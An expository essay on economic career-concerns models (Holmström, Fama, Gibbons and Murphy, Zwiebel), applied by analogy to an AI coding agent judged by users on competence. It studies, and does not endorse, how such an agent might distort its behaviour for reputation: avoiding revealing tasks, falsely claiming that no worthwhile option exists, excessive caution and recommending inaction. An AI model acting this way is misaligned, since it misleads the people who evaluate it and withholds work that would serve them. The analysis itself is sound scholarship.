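# Career concerns and the distortions they predict for AI agents judged on competence

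## What it means to be rewarded through reputation

Career concerns are the incentives people have when their present behaviour changes what others believe about their ability, and those beliefs decide their later pay or work. Economists have studied them since the early 1980s, first in company managers and later in other people who depend on their reputation, such as politicians facing voters. Career concerns often make people work harder, but under some conditions they also lead to wasted effort, excessive caution, imitation of peers and agreement with whoever is judging.

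A coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs software, is a simple example. A user pays it a flat fee to fix a fault in a billing program, whether or not the fix works. A week later, the user has another job and several systems to choose from, and will choose the same agent only if they think it did the first job well. The user cannot see how carefully the agent worked, only whether the billing program now runs, which depends on many things besides the quality of the repair.

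In economics, the coding system is the agent, the party that does the work and is judged on it, as a human manager would be. The user is the evaluator, who judges the agent and decides on its future work. For a manager, the evaluator may be a board of directors or the whole labour market. The evaluator tries to infer the agent's ability, a lasting quality that will matter again in the next job. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, concede that ability is amorphous in practice, since it can mean good decisions, leadership or a good fit with one firm. Most models reduce it to a single number, such as the profit a firm can expect under a given manager. For the coding agent, the number could be the chance that its repairs work on this user's kind of code.

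### How a result changes a belief

An agent's reputation is the evaluator's current belief about its ability. Before the job, the evaluator holds a prior belief. After seeing the result, the evaluator uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior belief. A model with two kinds of agent is enough to show how this works. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) used such a model for managers who choose investments.

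Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that the agent is able or weak. An able agent's repairs succeed 80 per cent of the time and a weak agent's 40 per cent. The overall chance of success is then

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

Able agents account for 0.4 of that 0.6, so if the repair works, the probability that the agent is able rises to 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67 per cent. If the repair fails, the probability falls to 0.1 / 0.4, or 25 per cent. The posterior from the first job serves as the prior for the second, so a second success in a row would raise the probability from 67 to 80 per cent.

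The two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is, average 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25, which is 50 per cent again. An evaluator who reasons correctly therefore expects, on average, to think no better or worse of the agent after the job. For the agent, the job is a gamble that can raise or lower its reputation, and Holmström's account of cautious managers starts from that gamble.

A result changes an evaluator's belief less when the evaluator is already sure whether the agent is able. A user who is 95 per cent confident that the agent is able moves only to about 97 per cent after a success, and a user who is certain does not move at all. A result also changes the belief less when able and weak agents succeed at similar rates. If weak agents succeeded 75 per cent of the time, a success would lift the belief from 50 to roughly 52 per cent. Career concerns therefore arise only when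 the evaluator has some doubt about the agent's ability and the results of the work help resolve it.

Hermalin and Weisbach review psychological research in which people depart from Bayesian updating by putting too much weight on the newest evidence and too little on what they knew before. They argue that this makes the models more relevant, since an evaluator who overreacts to each result gives the agent more reason to care about it. That seems right about the strength of the incentive, but it gives less support to the models' exact predictions, many of which assume an evaluator who makes no systematic mistakes.

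### What the evaluator expects the agent to do

The success rates in the example rest on an assumption about how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent can run extra checks that the user never sees, and that these raise the success rate to 90 per cent for an able agent and 50 per cent for a weak one. A user who expects the checks will put the chance that the agent is able at about 64 per cent after a success, instead of 67, and about 17 per cent after a failure, instead of 25. If the agent runs the checks, its reputation stays at 50 per cent on average. If it skips them while the user still assumes them, the average falls to about 45 per cent.

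If the user expects no checks, an agent that runs them anyway raises its average reputation to about 54 per cent. It will therefore run them if they take little effort and reputation is valuable, which makes the user's expectation wrong. In an equilibrium, the evaluator's expectation of the agent's behaviour is correct, and the agent, given that expectation, can do no better than behave as expected. When economists say that career concerns "predict" a distortion, they usually mean that it occurs in equilibrium, even though the evaluator knows about it and allows for it.

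### Incentives that no contract contains

The agent in the coding case gets the same flat fee whether or not the repair is good. Its incentive to do well comes from the next job, because the result changes the user's belief about its competence, and the user relies on that belief when choosing whom to hire next. Economists call such an incentive implicit because it isn't written into a contract. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1991) describes the same process for human workers. Employers use a worker's current output to revise their view of the worker's ability, and competition between employers then forces future wages to follow the revised view. The incentive is stronger for workers far from retirement, who have more years to benefit from a better reputation.

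Holmström argues that competition prevents a firm from removing a manager's career concerns with a constant wage and a request to act in the firm's interest. Once a manager looks able, other firms will bid for them, so an employer who wants to keep good people has to pay for reputation whether or not it promised to. The coding agent earns no wage, but a user's freedom to choose another system links its reputation to reward just as well.

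Explicit performance pay gives an agent a reason to produce even if everyone knows its ability exactly, whereas the career-concerns motive would then be gone. *Incentives and Careers in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1996) sets out the standard textbook contract, in which the wage is w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary, y is output and b is the share of each extra unit of output that the worker keeps. The two motives can also operate together. Gibbons and Murphy treat a worker's total incentive as the sum of the implicit part, from reputation, and the explicit part, from the contract, so a sensible employer sets the bonus according to how much incentive reputation already provides.

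### Fama's claim and Holmström's reply

The study of career concerns began with large companies, whose shareholders do not run them. Most shareholders spread their money over so many firms that they have little reason to watch any one manager closely, so one would expect managers to shirk or spend the firm's money on their own comfort.

Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the labour market for managers can keep them in check. A manager's history of successes and failures gives employers information about the manager's talents. A manager whose firm does badly may lose nothing in this year's salary and still earn less in later years, from this employer or another. Fama called it "full ex post settling up" when a manager eventually bears, through lower future wages, the whole cost of departing from what they agreed to do.

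Fama gave three conditions that together suffice for it. First, a manager's talents and taste for easy living must be uncertain and likely to change, so that the market has to infer them from performance. Second, the market must use this information rationally. Third, the resulting changes in future wages must matter enough to the manager to offset the gain from misbehaving. Fama admitted that the third condition, stated so generally, comes close to assuming the answer, and he built an example to make it concrete.

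In the example, a manager's expected output drifts at random from year to year, and measured output is expected output plus noise. Each year's wage equals the market's best estimate of expected output, which is a weighted average of all past results. Starting with the most recent year, the weights are (1 − φ), φ(1 − φ), φ²(1 − φ) and so on, where φ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the noise is larger. If φ = 0.5 and a year of shirking reduces output by 100, the next three years' wages are lower by 50, 25 and 12.5. The losses keep halving and add up to 100, so the manager gains nothing from shirking if the interest rate is zero.

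The wage losses add up to the full 100 only over an infinitely long career. If the measurements are noisy, say φ = 0.9, and the manager has five years left to work, the losses total only about 41. Fama recognized this limit and did not claim that settling up is always complete. He also noted that it can overshoot, since young economists can easily imagine that the quality of one article matters more to their own market value than to any publisher. He considered it an empirical question how much discipline the market supplies in a given case.

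Holmström's reply to Fama first appeared in 1982, in a volume honouring Lars Wahlbeck that few libraries held. Hermalin and Weisbach recall that students of contract theory treasured photocopies of it until the *Review of Economic Studies* reprinted it in 1999. Holmström agreed with Fama that beliefs about ability link today's performance to tomorrow's wage. But Fama had not explicitly modelled how much effort a manager would choose when employers anticipate that choice. Holmström did, and found that Fama's conclusion held only under narrow assumptions. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the economics prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, people at the start of their careers may work too hard, while older people with little left to prove tend to slack off.

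A manager with career concerns cares about the market value of their own talent, while the firm cares about its profits. Holmström observed that the two may be only weakly related, and that career concerns help or harm the firm depending on how closely the two align, a point that also applies in other settings. Effort raises both profits and reputation, so on effort they align fairly well, at least in direction. In the choice of investments they may not align at all, and Holmström found that the prospect of a future career creates a conflict there that would not exist in a single period of employment. Fama had shown that reputation can discipline an agent, but not that it leads the agent to do what the evaluator wants.

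### Other things that economists call reputation

The word "reputation" covers several mechanisms, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) sort models by whether the buyer is unsure of the seller's underlying type, the seller's hidden actions, or both. Holmström's model of career concerns involves both, and in it the seller is as unsure of their own type as the buyer is.

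When hidden action is the only problem, nobody learns anything about ability. Suppose every coding agent were equally able and the user knew it. An agent could still have reason to work carefully if the user would stop dealing with it after one careless job. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, stress that in such models of repeated dealings, past conduct affects future trust in some equilibria but not in others. If both sides expect the worst of each other from the start, their behaviour can bear this out. A related idea in labour economics is the efficiency wage, which Gibbons describes as paying everyone highly and dismissing those who perform too poorly.

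The mechanisms can be hard to tell apart from outside, as dismissals show. A board may replace a chief executive because it has learned something bad about their ability and expects a successor to do better. It may instead be carrying out a threat, which means replacing an executive who is no worse than the next one, at a cost to the firm, and the board must have committed itself to this in advance. Hermalin and Weisbach doubt that data on dismissals can separate the two. Even the share price on the day of the announcement is not a reliable guide, since the dismissal may reveal bad news that only the board had. A record of agents losing work after poor results is therefore consistent with career concerns but does not establish them.

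Other models concern reputations for honesty, toughness or reliability. Mailath and Samuelson give the example of a firm that serves a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort and always earns 1 more from low effort. The customer chooses a customised or a standard product and prefers the customised one only if high effort is more likely than not. In a single sale, the firm chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product and the firm earns 1. But suppose there is a small chance that the firm is a type that always makes high effort. Each time customers see high effort they did not expect, they raise their estimate of that chance, until they start to order the customised product. A patient ordinary firm can therefore earn close to 2 per period by making high effort too. Papers from the early 1980s used the same reasoning to explain why a chain store might fight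 its first competitors to keep later ones away.

The firm in that story knows its own type and profits from imitating another. In the usual career-concerns model, the agent knows no more about its ability than the evaluator does. Hermalin and Weisbach defend this as a fair approximation for executives, because their past results are public and nobody is certain how well they will fit a new firm. The models also differ in what people come to believe about the agent, and Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise anyone who applies them to ask what the reputation is for. In career-concerns models it is for ability, and an adviser may have that reputation without having persuaded anyone about its motives, as an adviser with a reputation for honesty has.

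If an AI agent's future use depended on how competent it seemed, would it show the distortions that these models predict for people? If so, would that be because the agent took this dependence into account when making choices, or only because training had kept the behaviour that evaluators liked?

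## Holmström's model of effort that passes for ability

The coding agent in the last section had a reason to run extra checks because the user could mistake a better result for greater ability. Holmström's first model predicts how much of this effort an agent will supply, how the amount changes over a career, and how it compares with the efficient amount.

### Output, expected effort and the wage

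In each period the agent produces output

y = θ + a + ε,

where θ is ability, a is effort and ε is noise, or luck that averages zero. The evaluator sees y but none of its three parts, and the agent knows only its own effort. Both start with the same belief about θ, a bell-shaped (normal) distribution whose mean, m, is the agent's reputation. The noise is normal too. Effort costs the agent g(a), and each further unit costs more than the one before.

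An extra unit of effort adds exactly as much to output as an extra unit of ability, so the evaluator can't tell them apart by looking at y. It can, however, work out how much effort an agent in this position will choose. Call that amount a*. The evaluator subtracts it from output,

z = y − a*,

and if the agent has behaved as expected, z is ability plus noise. The new reputation is a weighted average of the old one and z:

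new m = μ × old m + (1 − μ) × z.

The weight μ is the variance of the noise divided by the sum of the variances of the noise and the belief about ability. If luck matters a great deal, μ is close to 1 and one result hardly changes the belief. If the two variances are equal, the new reputation lies halfway between the old one and z.

Employers compete for the agent and pay before the work begins, so each period's wage equals the output they expect, m + a*, and nothing the agent does during that period can change it. Effort benefits the agent only by raising m, which raises wages in later periods.

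### Why the agent works although nobody is fooled

Suppose a career lasts two periods. The belief about ability and the noise both have variance 1, effort a costs a²/2, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a unit of pay next period is worth 0.9 units now. The efficient effort is 1, where the marginal cost of effort, a, equals the one unit of output that each unit of effort adds.

In the second period there is no later wage to influence, so the agent makes no effort and employers expect none. In the first period, a unit of effort raises z by 1, which raises both the agent's reputation and the second-period wage by 0.5. That wage increase is worth 0.45 today. The agent increases effort until its marginal cost reaches 0.45. Since marginal cost equals the effort level a, effort is 0.45, less than half the efficient level.

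Suppose the agent starts with a reputation of 10. Employers expect effort of 0.45 and pay 10.45 in advance. If output is 11.45, they subtract the 0.45 they expected from effort, move their belief halfway from 10 to 11 and pay 10.5 in the second period. If the same agent had made no effort and had the same luck, output would have been 11. Employers would still have subtracted 0.45, and the second wage would have been 10.275. The agent would have saved 0.10 in effort and lost 0.225 in wages, worth 0.20 when discounted.

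Nobody is fooled in this equilibrium, since z on average equals the agent's true ability. The agent must still work, because employers would take the lower output from any less effort as a sign of low ability. Hermalin and Weisbach compare the manager to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Economists call this signal jamming, meaning unobserved action that shifts the evidence from which an evaluator infers ability. Hermalin and Weisbach trace the term to a 1986 article by Fudenberg and Tirole and note that the behaviour is sometimes less bad than the term suggests. Here the agent's effort produces something useful, and employers pay for it in the first wage, which includes 0.45 for expected effort.

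The agent is worse off because it can't commit to more effort. If it could commit to effort of 1, its first wage would rise by 0.55 and its effort cost by only 0.40. Since it can't, employers know it will stop at 0.45 and pay it accordingly.

The starting reputation of 10 does not affect the level of effort. An agent with a reputation of 2 or 50 would also choose 0.45, because a unit of effort changes the next wage by the same amount at any reputation. This depends on the assumption that output is a plain sum, which a later example drops.

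### The condition for effort in a longer career

With more periods to come, the same unit of effort pays several times. Effort in period t raises the next reputation by 1 − μₜ. When the following result arrives, the evaluator keeps a fraction μₜ₊₁ of that gain, a period later a fraction μₜ₊₂ of what is left, and so on. Writing β for the discount factor and g′(a) for the cost of a little more effort, the agent chooses effort so that

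g′(aₜ) = β(1 − μₜ) × (1 + βμₜ₊₁ + β²μₜ₊₁μₜ₊₂ + …).

This is a first-order condition. The left side is the disutility of a little more effort, and the right side is the present value of all the later wage increases it brings.

The condition above is the corrected version from Heinsalu (2018), *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*. Heinsalu found that Holmström's version for an agent of unchanging ability counts the current period's wage among those that effort raises, although the employer has already paid it. In the two-period example, this extra term would raise the calculated effort from 0.45 to 1.45. Holmström's more general version leaves out the current wage but multiplies every later gain by an extra factor of μ. The corrections matter for computing effort, but Heinsalu concludes that Holmström's qualitative results still hold.

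### Fixed ability and fading effort

If ability never changes, each result makes the evaluator more certain of it, so the weight μ climbs towards 1 and each new result counts for less. Hermalin and Weisbach calculate that in a ten-period career, with equal variances and a discount factor of 0.9, a unit of effort in the first period adds about 1.35 to the present value of later wages. When effort costs a²/2, the agent's effort equals this return, and the same formula gives effort in the other periods.

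| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (efficient level 1) | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |

The agent starts out working about a third harder than is efficient. A unit of effort adds one unit to output once, but employers who mistake it for ability pay more in every later period. They raise the second wage by half a unit, the third by a third, the fourth by a quarter and so on. Discounted over nine periods, these increases add up to more than the one unit of output that the effort produced. Employers foresee the effort and subtract it when they judge ability, so an agent who worked less than they expected would seem less able and earn less.

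Effort then falls for two reasons: the agent has fewer periods left in which to collect the rewards, and its ability is better known. Removing retirement from the example isolates the second. In an endless career, effort starts at about 1.56 and falls to 0.53 by the tenth period and 0.15 by the fiftieth, entirely because the evaluator grows more certain of the agent's ability.

Heinsalu adds that effort fades to zero only if even the smallest amount is a burden to the agent, a condition Holmström left out. If the first few hours of work are no burden, effort falls to that level and stays there. The cost a²/2 meets the condition because it is positive for any effort above zero.

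### How changing ability keeps effort up

Holmström next let ability drift. Each period it moves up or down by a random amount that averages zero, as it might for a manager whose industry is changing. Old results then tell the evaluator less and less about the agent's present ability. (An AI model's ability is fixed if its developer has frozen it and may drift if the developer keeps updating it.)

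After enough periods the process reaches a stationary state, in which each result removes exactly as much uncertainty as the drift puts back. The weight μ stops changing, and its level depends on r, the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the noise:

μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r).

With μ constant, the sum in the first-order condition is a geometric series, and the condition shrinks to

g′(a) = β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ).

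If the drift variance equals the noise variance, r is 1 and μ is about 0.38. With β at 0.9, effort is 0.9 × 0.62 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.38), or about 0.85. If the drift variance is a tenth of the noise variance, μ rises to 0.73 and effort falls to about 0.71. The table also includes a slower drift and a more patient agent.

| Drift variance ÷ noise variance | Weight on the latest result | Effort, β = 0.9 | Effort, β = 0.99 |
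|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Effort is higher when ability changes faster and when output is a less noisy measure of ability. In both cases the evaluator gives more weight to recent results, so the reward for effort comes sooner and is discounted less. An evaluator who wants effort therefore benefits somewhat from remaining unsure of the agent's ability.

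Hermalin and Weisbach point out that the discount factor can include a constant chance of the career ending as well as impatience. An agent that discounts the next period by 5 per cent and has a 95 per cent chance of still being employed in that period has a combined factor of about 0.9.

Fama's conclusion that the labour market fully disciplines managers is a special case of this model. If the agent doesn't discount the future (β = 1), the right side of the condition is (1 − μ)/(1 − μ) = 1, and effort is efficient. One unit of effort then raises successive wages by 1 − μ, μ(1 − μ), μ²(1 − μ) and so on. These are the weights in Fama's example, with μ in place of φ, and they add up to 1. The result also requires an endless career, an agent indifferent to risk, drifting ability, output that is a plain sum of ability and effort, and an evaluator whose learning has already settled down.

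Heinsalu notes that without discounting, the agent's total pay over an endless career is infinite whatever it does, so "the best effort" has no clear meaning and the first-order condition itself has to serve as the definition. If ability is also fixed, the wage effects are a half, a third, a quarter and so on, a sum that grows without limit, so no finite effort satisfies the condition. Fama's result is safer to read as a statement about very patient agents. At a discount factor of 0.99, effort comes within a few per cent of the efficient level unless ability drifts very slowly.

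The stationary figures also leave out beginners. Suppose the drift variance is a tenth of the noise variance, β is 0.9, and the evaluator's initial variance on a newcomer's ability equals the noise variance. The newcomer's effort is then about 1.14 in the first period, 0.92 in the second and 0.81 in the third, falling toward 0.71. Effort would instead start low and rise if the evaluator began more certain about the newcomer's ability than it would be in the long run. Holmström thought effort usually falls, but his only support was a comparison of age groups within job categories by Medoff and Abraham, in which younger workers appeared more productive, and he admitted that the evidence was not overwhelming.

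### When a reputation for ability pays too well

In the stationary state, effort never exceeds the efficient level, but this result depends on an extra unit of ability being worth the same to employers however able the worker is. This is often not the case, because employers put people they believe to be able into jobs where ability matters more.

Suppose the two-period career now has two jobs in the second period. An agent of ability θ produces θ in the ordinary job and 5θ − 40 in the senior one. Output is equal in the two jobs at an ability of 10, so employers promote anyone whose reputation ends up above 10. An agent who starts at exactly 10 has an even chance of promotion. For that agent, a little more reputation is worth 1 per unit in the ordinary job and 5 in the senior job, or 3 on average. First-period effort is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35, three times what it was without the senior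 job.

The efficient level is still 1, because the work done in the first period hasn't changed. The last 0.35 units of effort produce 0.35 units of output but cost the agent 0.41. Holmström compared such cases with an extreme one, in which students work hard for grades although nothing they do at school makes them more productive. Agents work too little, however, if each increase in ability is worth less to employers than the one before.

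### Adding a bonus

Employers in Holmström's model can't write contracts that tie pay to output. Gibbons and Murphy allowed such contracts and assumed that workers are risk-averse. They predicted that bonuses would rise most steeply with output for workers close to retirement.

The reasoning starts from the ordinary trade-off between incentives and insurance. In the standard contract, w = s + by, a larger share b makes the agent work harder but also exposes it to luck, for which the employer has to compensate it. According to Gibbons, the best share with an effort cost of a²/2 is

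b = 1 / (1 + ρσ²),

where ρ measures how much the agent dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of output.

Suppose ρ is 0.2, the career again has two periods, both variances are 1 and the agent doesn't discount. The first result halves the variance of beliefs about ability, so in the second period the variance of output is 1.5 and the best share is 0.769. The best share in the first period is lower, and the study notes *Gibbons Murphy (1992)* give three reasons.

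The bonus covers 0.489 of each unit of output in the first period and 0.769 in the second, for three reasons. First, ability is less well known at the start, so the variance of output is 2, which alone lowers the share to 0.714. Second, career concerns already encourage effort in the first period, because employers set the part of second-period pay outside the bonus according to reputation. A unit of first-period effort raises reputation by a half and hence later pay by 0.115, so the first bonus can be smaller by that amount. Third, an agent who turns out to be weak will earn less in both periods, and a further cut to the first bonus, 0.110 in this example, insures it against part of that loss.

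Gibbons and Murphy then looked at the pay of chief executives in a sample of large American companies. Hermalin and Weisbach report that salary and bonus in this sample responded significantly more strongly to performance among executives at the end of their careers than among those in mid-career. Gibbons cites similar evidence on venture capitalists from Gompers and Lerner.

The finding agrees with the theory, but other explanations are possible. Hermalin and Weisbach observe that a successful executive gains power over the board and can use it to get better pay. They add that boards dismiss executives for poor performance mostly in the first few years, and that to get anyone to accept that risk, boards may have to promise generous treatment later to those who survive. Either process could make pay rise with performance late in a career even if career concerns had no effect on effort.

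In a separate 1986 study, Murphy found the seemingly opposite result that the link between executives' pay and performance was strongest early in their tenure. Employers learn most about an executive in those years, so a good year should then raise pay substantially. Near retirement, a good year changes pay less through reputation, but a contractual bonus may be large. The two findings are therefore compatible, provided that researchers can separate what an executive earns under this year's contract from what a changed reputation adds to pay.

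### Evidence from pay and from investment funds

None of this shows that career concerns change how hard people work. Hermalin and Weisbach consider a direct test on field data impossible. A researcher would need to know the agent's discount factor, when the career will end, and the variances of ability and luck, and would still have no measure of effort. Studies have therefore tested other implications of the model, mainly that pay should follow beliefs about ability.

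The evidence on that point is fairly good. Boschen and Smith (1995), as reviewed by Hermalin and Weisbach, found that a good year raises a chief executive's pay for the next four to five years, and that the total effect is roughly ten times the effect in that year alone. The gain eventually fades, as it would if ability drifted and the evaluator gradually gave old results less weight.

Investment managers' fees usually rise with the money they manage, and investors move money towards funds that have done well, so a higher return today can raise a manager's future fees. Chung and colleagues (2012) and Lim and colleagues (2016), whose results Hermalin and Weisbach compare, estimated the size of this indirect reward. For a typical private-equity fund, it was 63 per cent as large as the direct reward from profit shares and the managers' own holdings. For a typical hedge fund, it was about three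 times as large. The ratio fell with a hedge fund's age, from 5.5 in a new fund to 3.3 in a three-year-old one, as expected if investors learn most from a fund's first results. These figures measure the incentive rather than managers' response to it, but they show that the reward for reputation can exceed even the industry's very large explicit bonuses.

Taylor's (2013) estimates for chief executives, which Hermalin and Weisbach also report, fit the model less well. In the two-period example, employers cut the wage after a bad result exactly as readily as they raise it after a good one. Taylor estimates that executives capture about half of any increase in company value that comes from good news about them, but are almost completely insured against bad news. The agent in Holmström's model keeps working because a shortfall would reduce its pay. That threat is much weaker for these executives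 than the model assumes, though they can still lose their jobs.

### Career concerns in the laboratory

Experiments can provide information that field data lack, because the experimenter controls how much each person knows and can record what each person does. But laboratory subjects often repay a generous wage with extra effort out of a sense of fairness, so effort alone is weak evidence that they care about their reputation. The experimenter also needs to know what employers believe and whether workers respond to those beliefs.

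Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2004), in *An experimental test of career concerns*, tested Holmström's mechanism in a laboratory labour market. They focused mainly on the assumption that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, because equilibrium effort depends on employers subtracting the right amount from the output they see. They therefore examined beliefs as well as behaviour, with subjects acting as both workers and employers.

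The later, peer-reviewed version, *Career concerns incentives*, reports that signal jamming gave workers an incentive to exert effort. On average, subjects' beliefs were remarkably close to how others played, which supports the claim that nobody is systematically fooled about effort. But when bidding, employers showed a mild winner's curse, the tendency for an auction's winner to be a bidder who overestimated the prize and so pays too much. They paid somewhat more than expected output, whereas competition in the model sets the wage equal to it.

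Holmström's equilibrium also assumes that the agent and the evaluator already understand each other's reasoning. The subjects in the experiment came closer to that only with practice, and their mistakes took time to decline. The model is therefore probably more accurate for a market in which both sides have been through many rounds of hiring than for one in which an evaluator is judging an unfamiliar kind of agent for the first time.

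## Why concern for reputation makes agents cautious

In Holmström's effort model, the agent has one task and chooses only how hard to work at it. Most agents also have some choice about which tasks to take on. Suppose the fault in the billing program comes from an old module. Rewriting the module would save the user money on average, but the rewrite could fail visibly, whereas the user would learn little about the coding agent's skill from a small patch. An agent shows conservatism when it avoids a worthwhile action, such as the rewrite, because the outcome would reveal something about its ability.

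Ordinary risk aversion concerns money. A manager who owns shares in the firm may turn down a risky project because failure would cost them part of their savings. A fixed salary removes that motive, and Holmström pointed out that a large public company loses almost nothing by paying one, since it hardly needs its manager to bear its risks. A manager on a fixed salary still has career concerns and so remains cautious, but this caution depends on different features of a project. They can back a mine that will lose a fortune if the copper price falls, since nobody blames them for the copper price. A small project whose result depends mostly on their own judgement is a greater threat to their reputation.

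### A gamble with no expected gain

In Holmström's first example, a manager looks through a pool of projects and proposes at most one. Superiors can check the facts about a proposed project, so the manager can't misdescribe it, but they can't see the projects the manager didn't propose. Neither side knows whether the manager is talented.

Suppose talented and untalented managers succeed as often as the able and weak coding agents did, 80 and 40 per cent of the time. Success then raises a reputation of 50 per cent to 67 and failure lowers it to 25, with no gain on average. If each percentage point is worth $1,000 in next year's wage, proposing the project gives the manager a 60 per cent chance of about $67,000 and a 40 per cent chance of $25,000. The manager can instead get a certain $50,000 by claiming that no worthwhile project came up, which nobody can disprove. A manager who is indifferent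 to risk may as well propose whatever the firm would like best, but a risk-averse manager will claim to have found nothing.

The manager chooses based on the gap between the success rates of talented and untalented people, not on the project's profit. Suppose a second project has the same payoffs but succeeds 62 per cent of the time under a talented manager and 58 per cent under an untalented one. Its overall chance of success is also 60 per cent, so the firm values the two projects equally. The manager much prefers the second, because success would raise their reputation only to about 52 per cent and failure would lower it only to about 48 per cent.

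Hermalin and Weisbach show that the same fear can lead a risk-averse manager to choose the riskiest project available. Suppose employers' belief about the manager's ability has a variance of 1. If they know that a project's noise also has a variance of 1, they give its result a weight of 0.5, and the manager's future reputation has a variance of 0.5. If they know that the noise has a variance of 4, they cut the weight to 0.2, and the variance of reputation falls to 0.2, so the noisier project is safer for the manager. But if employers can't see which project the manager chose and expect the quieter one, they keep the weight at 0.5. The noisier project would then raise the variance of reputation to 1.25, so the manager avoids it. In either case, a manager who can plausibly claim that no project is available never undertakes one.

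### Caution without risk aversion

In Holmström's second example, the manager is not averse to risk. A single project earns the firm 1 if it succeeds and loses it 1 if it fails. An untalented manager succeeds half the time. A talented manager succeeds with probability s, which differs from project to project and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The manager sees s but can't prove it, and still doesn't know whether they are talented. The firm wants the manager to invest whenever s is at least 0.5.

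Suppose the probability of talent is 0.5 and employers expect the manager to follow the firm's rule. The projects that go ahead then have an average s of 0.75, which employers use to interpret results. Success raises the manager's reputation to 0.6, failure lowers it to 0.33, and declining to invest leaves it at 0.5. Because later wages are proportional to reputation, the manager invests only if doing so gives an expected reputation of at least 0.5, which requires an overall chance of success of at least 0.625. A project with an s of 0.5 succeeds only half the time and would lower the manager's expected reputation to 0.467. The manager therefore invests only when s is at least 0.75, since 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.

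The cutoff equals the average s because employers' beliefs are correct on average across all the projects that go ahead. Employers can't tell a marginal project from an excellent one, so they judge a manager with a marginal project by the success rate of the average project, and that manager can expect to lose reputation.

Once employers anticipate a cutoff of 0.75, they expect an average s of 0.875, and the manager's cutoff rises again.

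| Cutoff employers expect | Average s of projects that go ahead | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Cutoff the manager uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.9375 |

Each revision halves the remaining distance to 1, and the manager ends up never investing. Holmström compared this with Akerlof's "lemons" model, in which buyers who can't judge the quality of used cars offer a price so low that owners of good cars won't sell. (Investing in every project would also be self-consistent, because talented managers would then succeed no more often than others and results would reveal nothing. The firm would still earn zero on average.)

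Such complete paralysis occurs only if the manager gains nothing from the project's success. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) studies an expert who recommends a risky option only if a private signal is strong enough. Stronger career concerns raise this cutoff, but a bonus for success can lower it to any level the client wants. In Holmström's example, a manager with an s of 0.5 expects to lose 0.033 of reputation, worth about 0.008 in later wages. If employers expect the manager to follow the firm's rule, a bonus of 0.017 for each success offsets this wage loss and costs the firm less than 2 per cent of what the success earns.

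### Insuring the manager

A firm could also protect the manager from the consequences of a bad result. In *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa (1986) found that the best contract for a manager with these fears resembles an option. The wage rises if the manager's reputation improves, and the contract insures the manager if it declines.

That protection creates the opposite problem, because the manager would then like to try almost any project that might show talent, including some that lose money for the firm. Suppose the manager in the first example has a guaranteed wage of $50,000. Proposing the revealing project gives an expected wage of 0.6 × $66,667 + 0.4 × $50,000, or $60,000, compared with $50,000 for proposing nothing. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa conclude that the firm will often have to ration capital instead of letting the manager invest in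 anything that covers its cost.

Their 1984 working paper finds that the best investment rule accepts fewer projects than the cost of capital would justify. An outsider who sees a firm turn down profitable projects therefore can't tell whether its managers are timid or its owners are restraining managers they have insured against pay cuts. Taylor estimates that bad news about chief executives hardly lowers their pay. This fits a contract with such insurance better than it fits Holmström's examples, and it suggests that executives who keep their jobs have less reason for caution than those examples imply.

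### Avoiding unusual projects

Managers may also be cautious about doing anything unusual, even when it is better than the usual practice. *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) presents a model in which most managers may refuse an innovation that gives the firm a better chance of reaching any given level of profit. Firms that follow the industry standard share much of their luck, so an evaluator can filter it out by comparing their managers. The evaluator has no such benchmark for an innovator, whose bad year might reflect low ability or a problem with the new method.

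Zwiebel assumes that rewards drop abruptly when performance is poor, as they would on dismissal, so how much managers value an accurate benchmark depends on their ability. As a simplified example, suppose a board dismisses any manager whose measured performance falls below zero. Measured performance is the manager's ability plus an error, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 under the standard method and 2 under the innovation. The innovation also adds 0.3 to performance.

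| Manager's ability | Chance of dismissal, standard method | Chance of dismissal, innovation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 98% | 64% |
| 1 (average) | 2% | 26% |
| 5 (outstanding) | about 0% | 0.4% |

Zwiebel predicts that very able and very weak managers innovate more than those in between. An average manager is safe if the board measures ability accurately, and so has the most to lose from an innovation that makes the measure less accurate. A weak manager would almost certainly be fired under an accurate measure, so the larger error helps. An outstanding manager is so far above the standard for keeping the job that the error hardly matters, and the innovation's better results can decide the choice.

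In Holmström's first example, the manager is cautious to avoid a result that would reveal their ability. Zwiebel's average manager is cautious for the opposite reason. They want to be measured accurately because the result will confirm that they are good enough to keep. Refusing an innovation is therefore weak evidence that a manager has something to hide.

### Recommending inaction

An adviser's recommendation can sometimes prevent the outcome that would have tested it. If an analyst warns an investor against a start-up and nobody else funds it, the investor never learns whether it would have made money. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) models advisers in this position, including film critics and journal referees.

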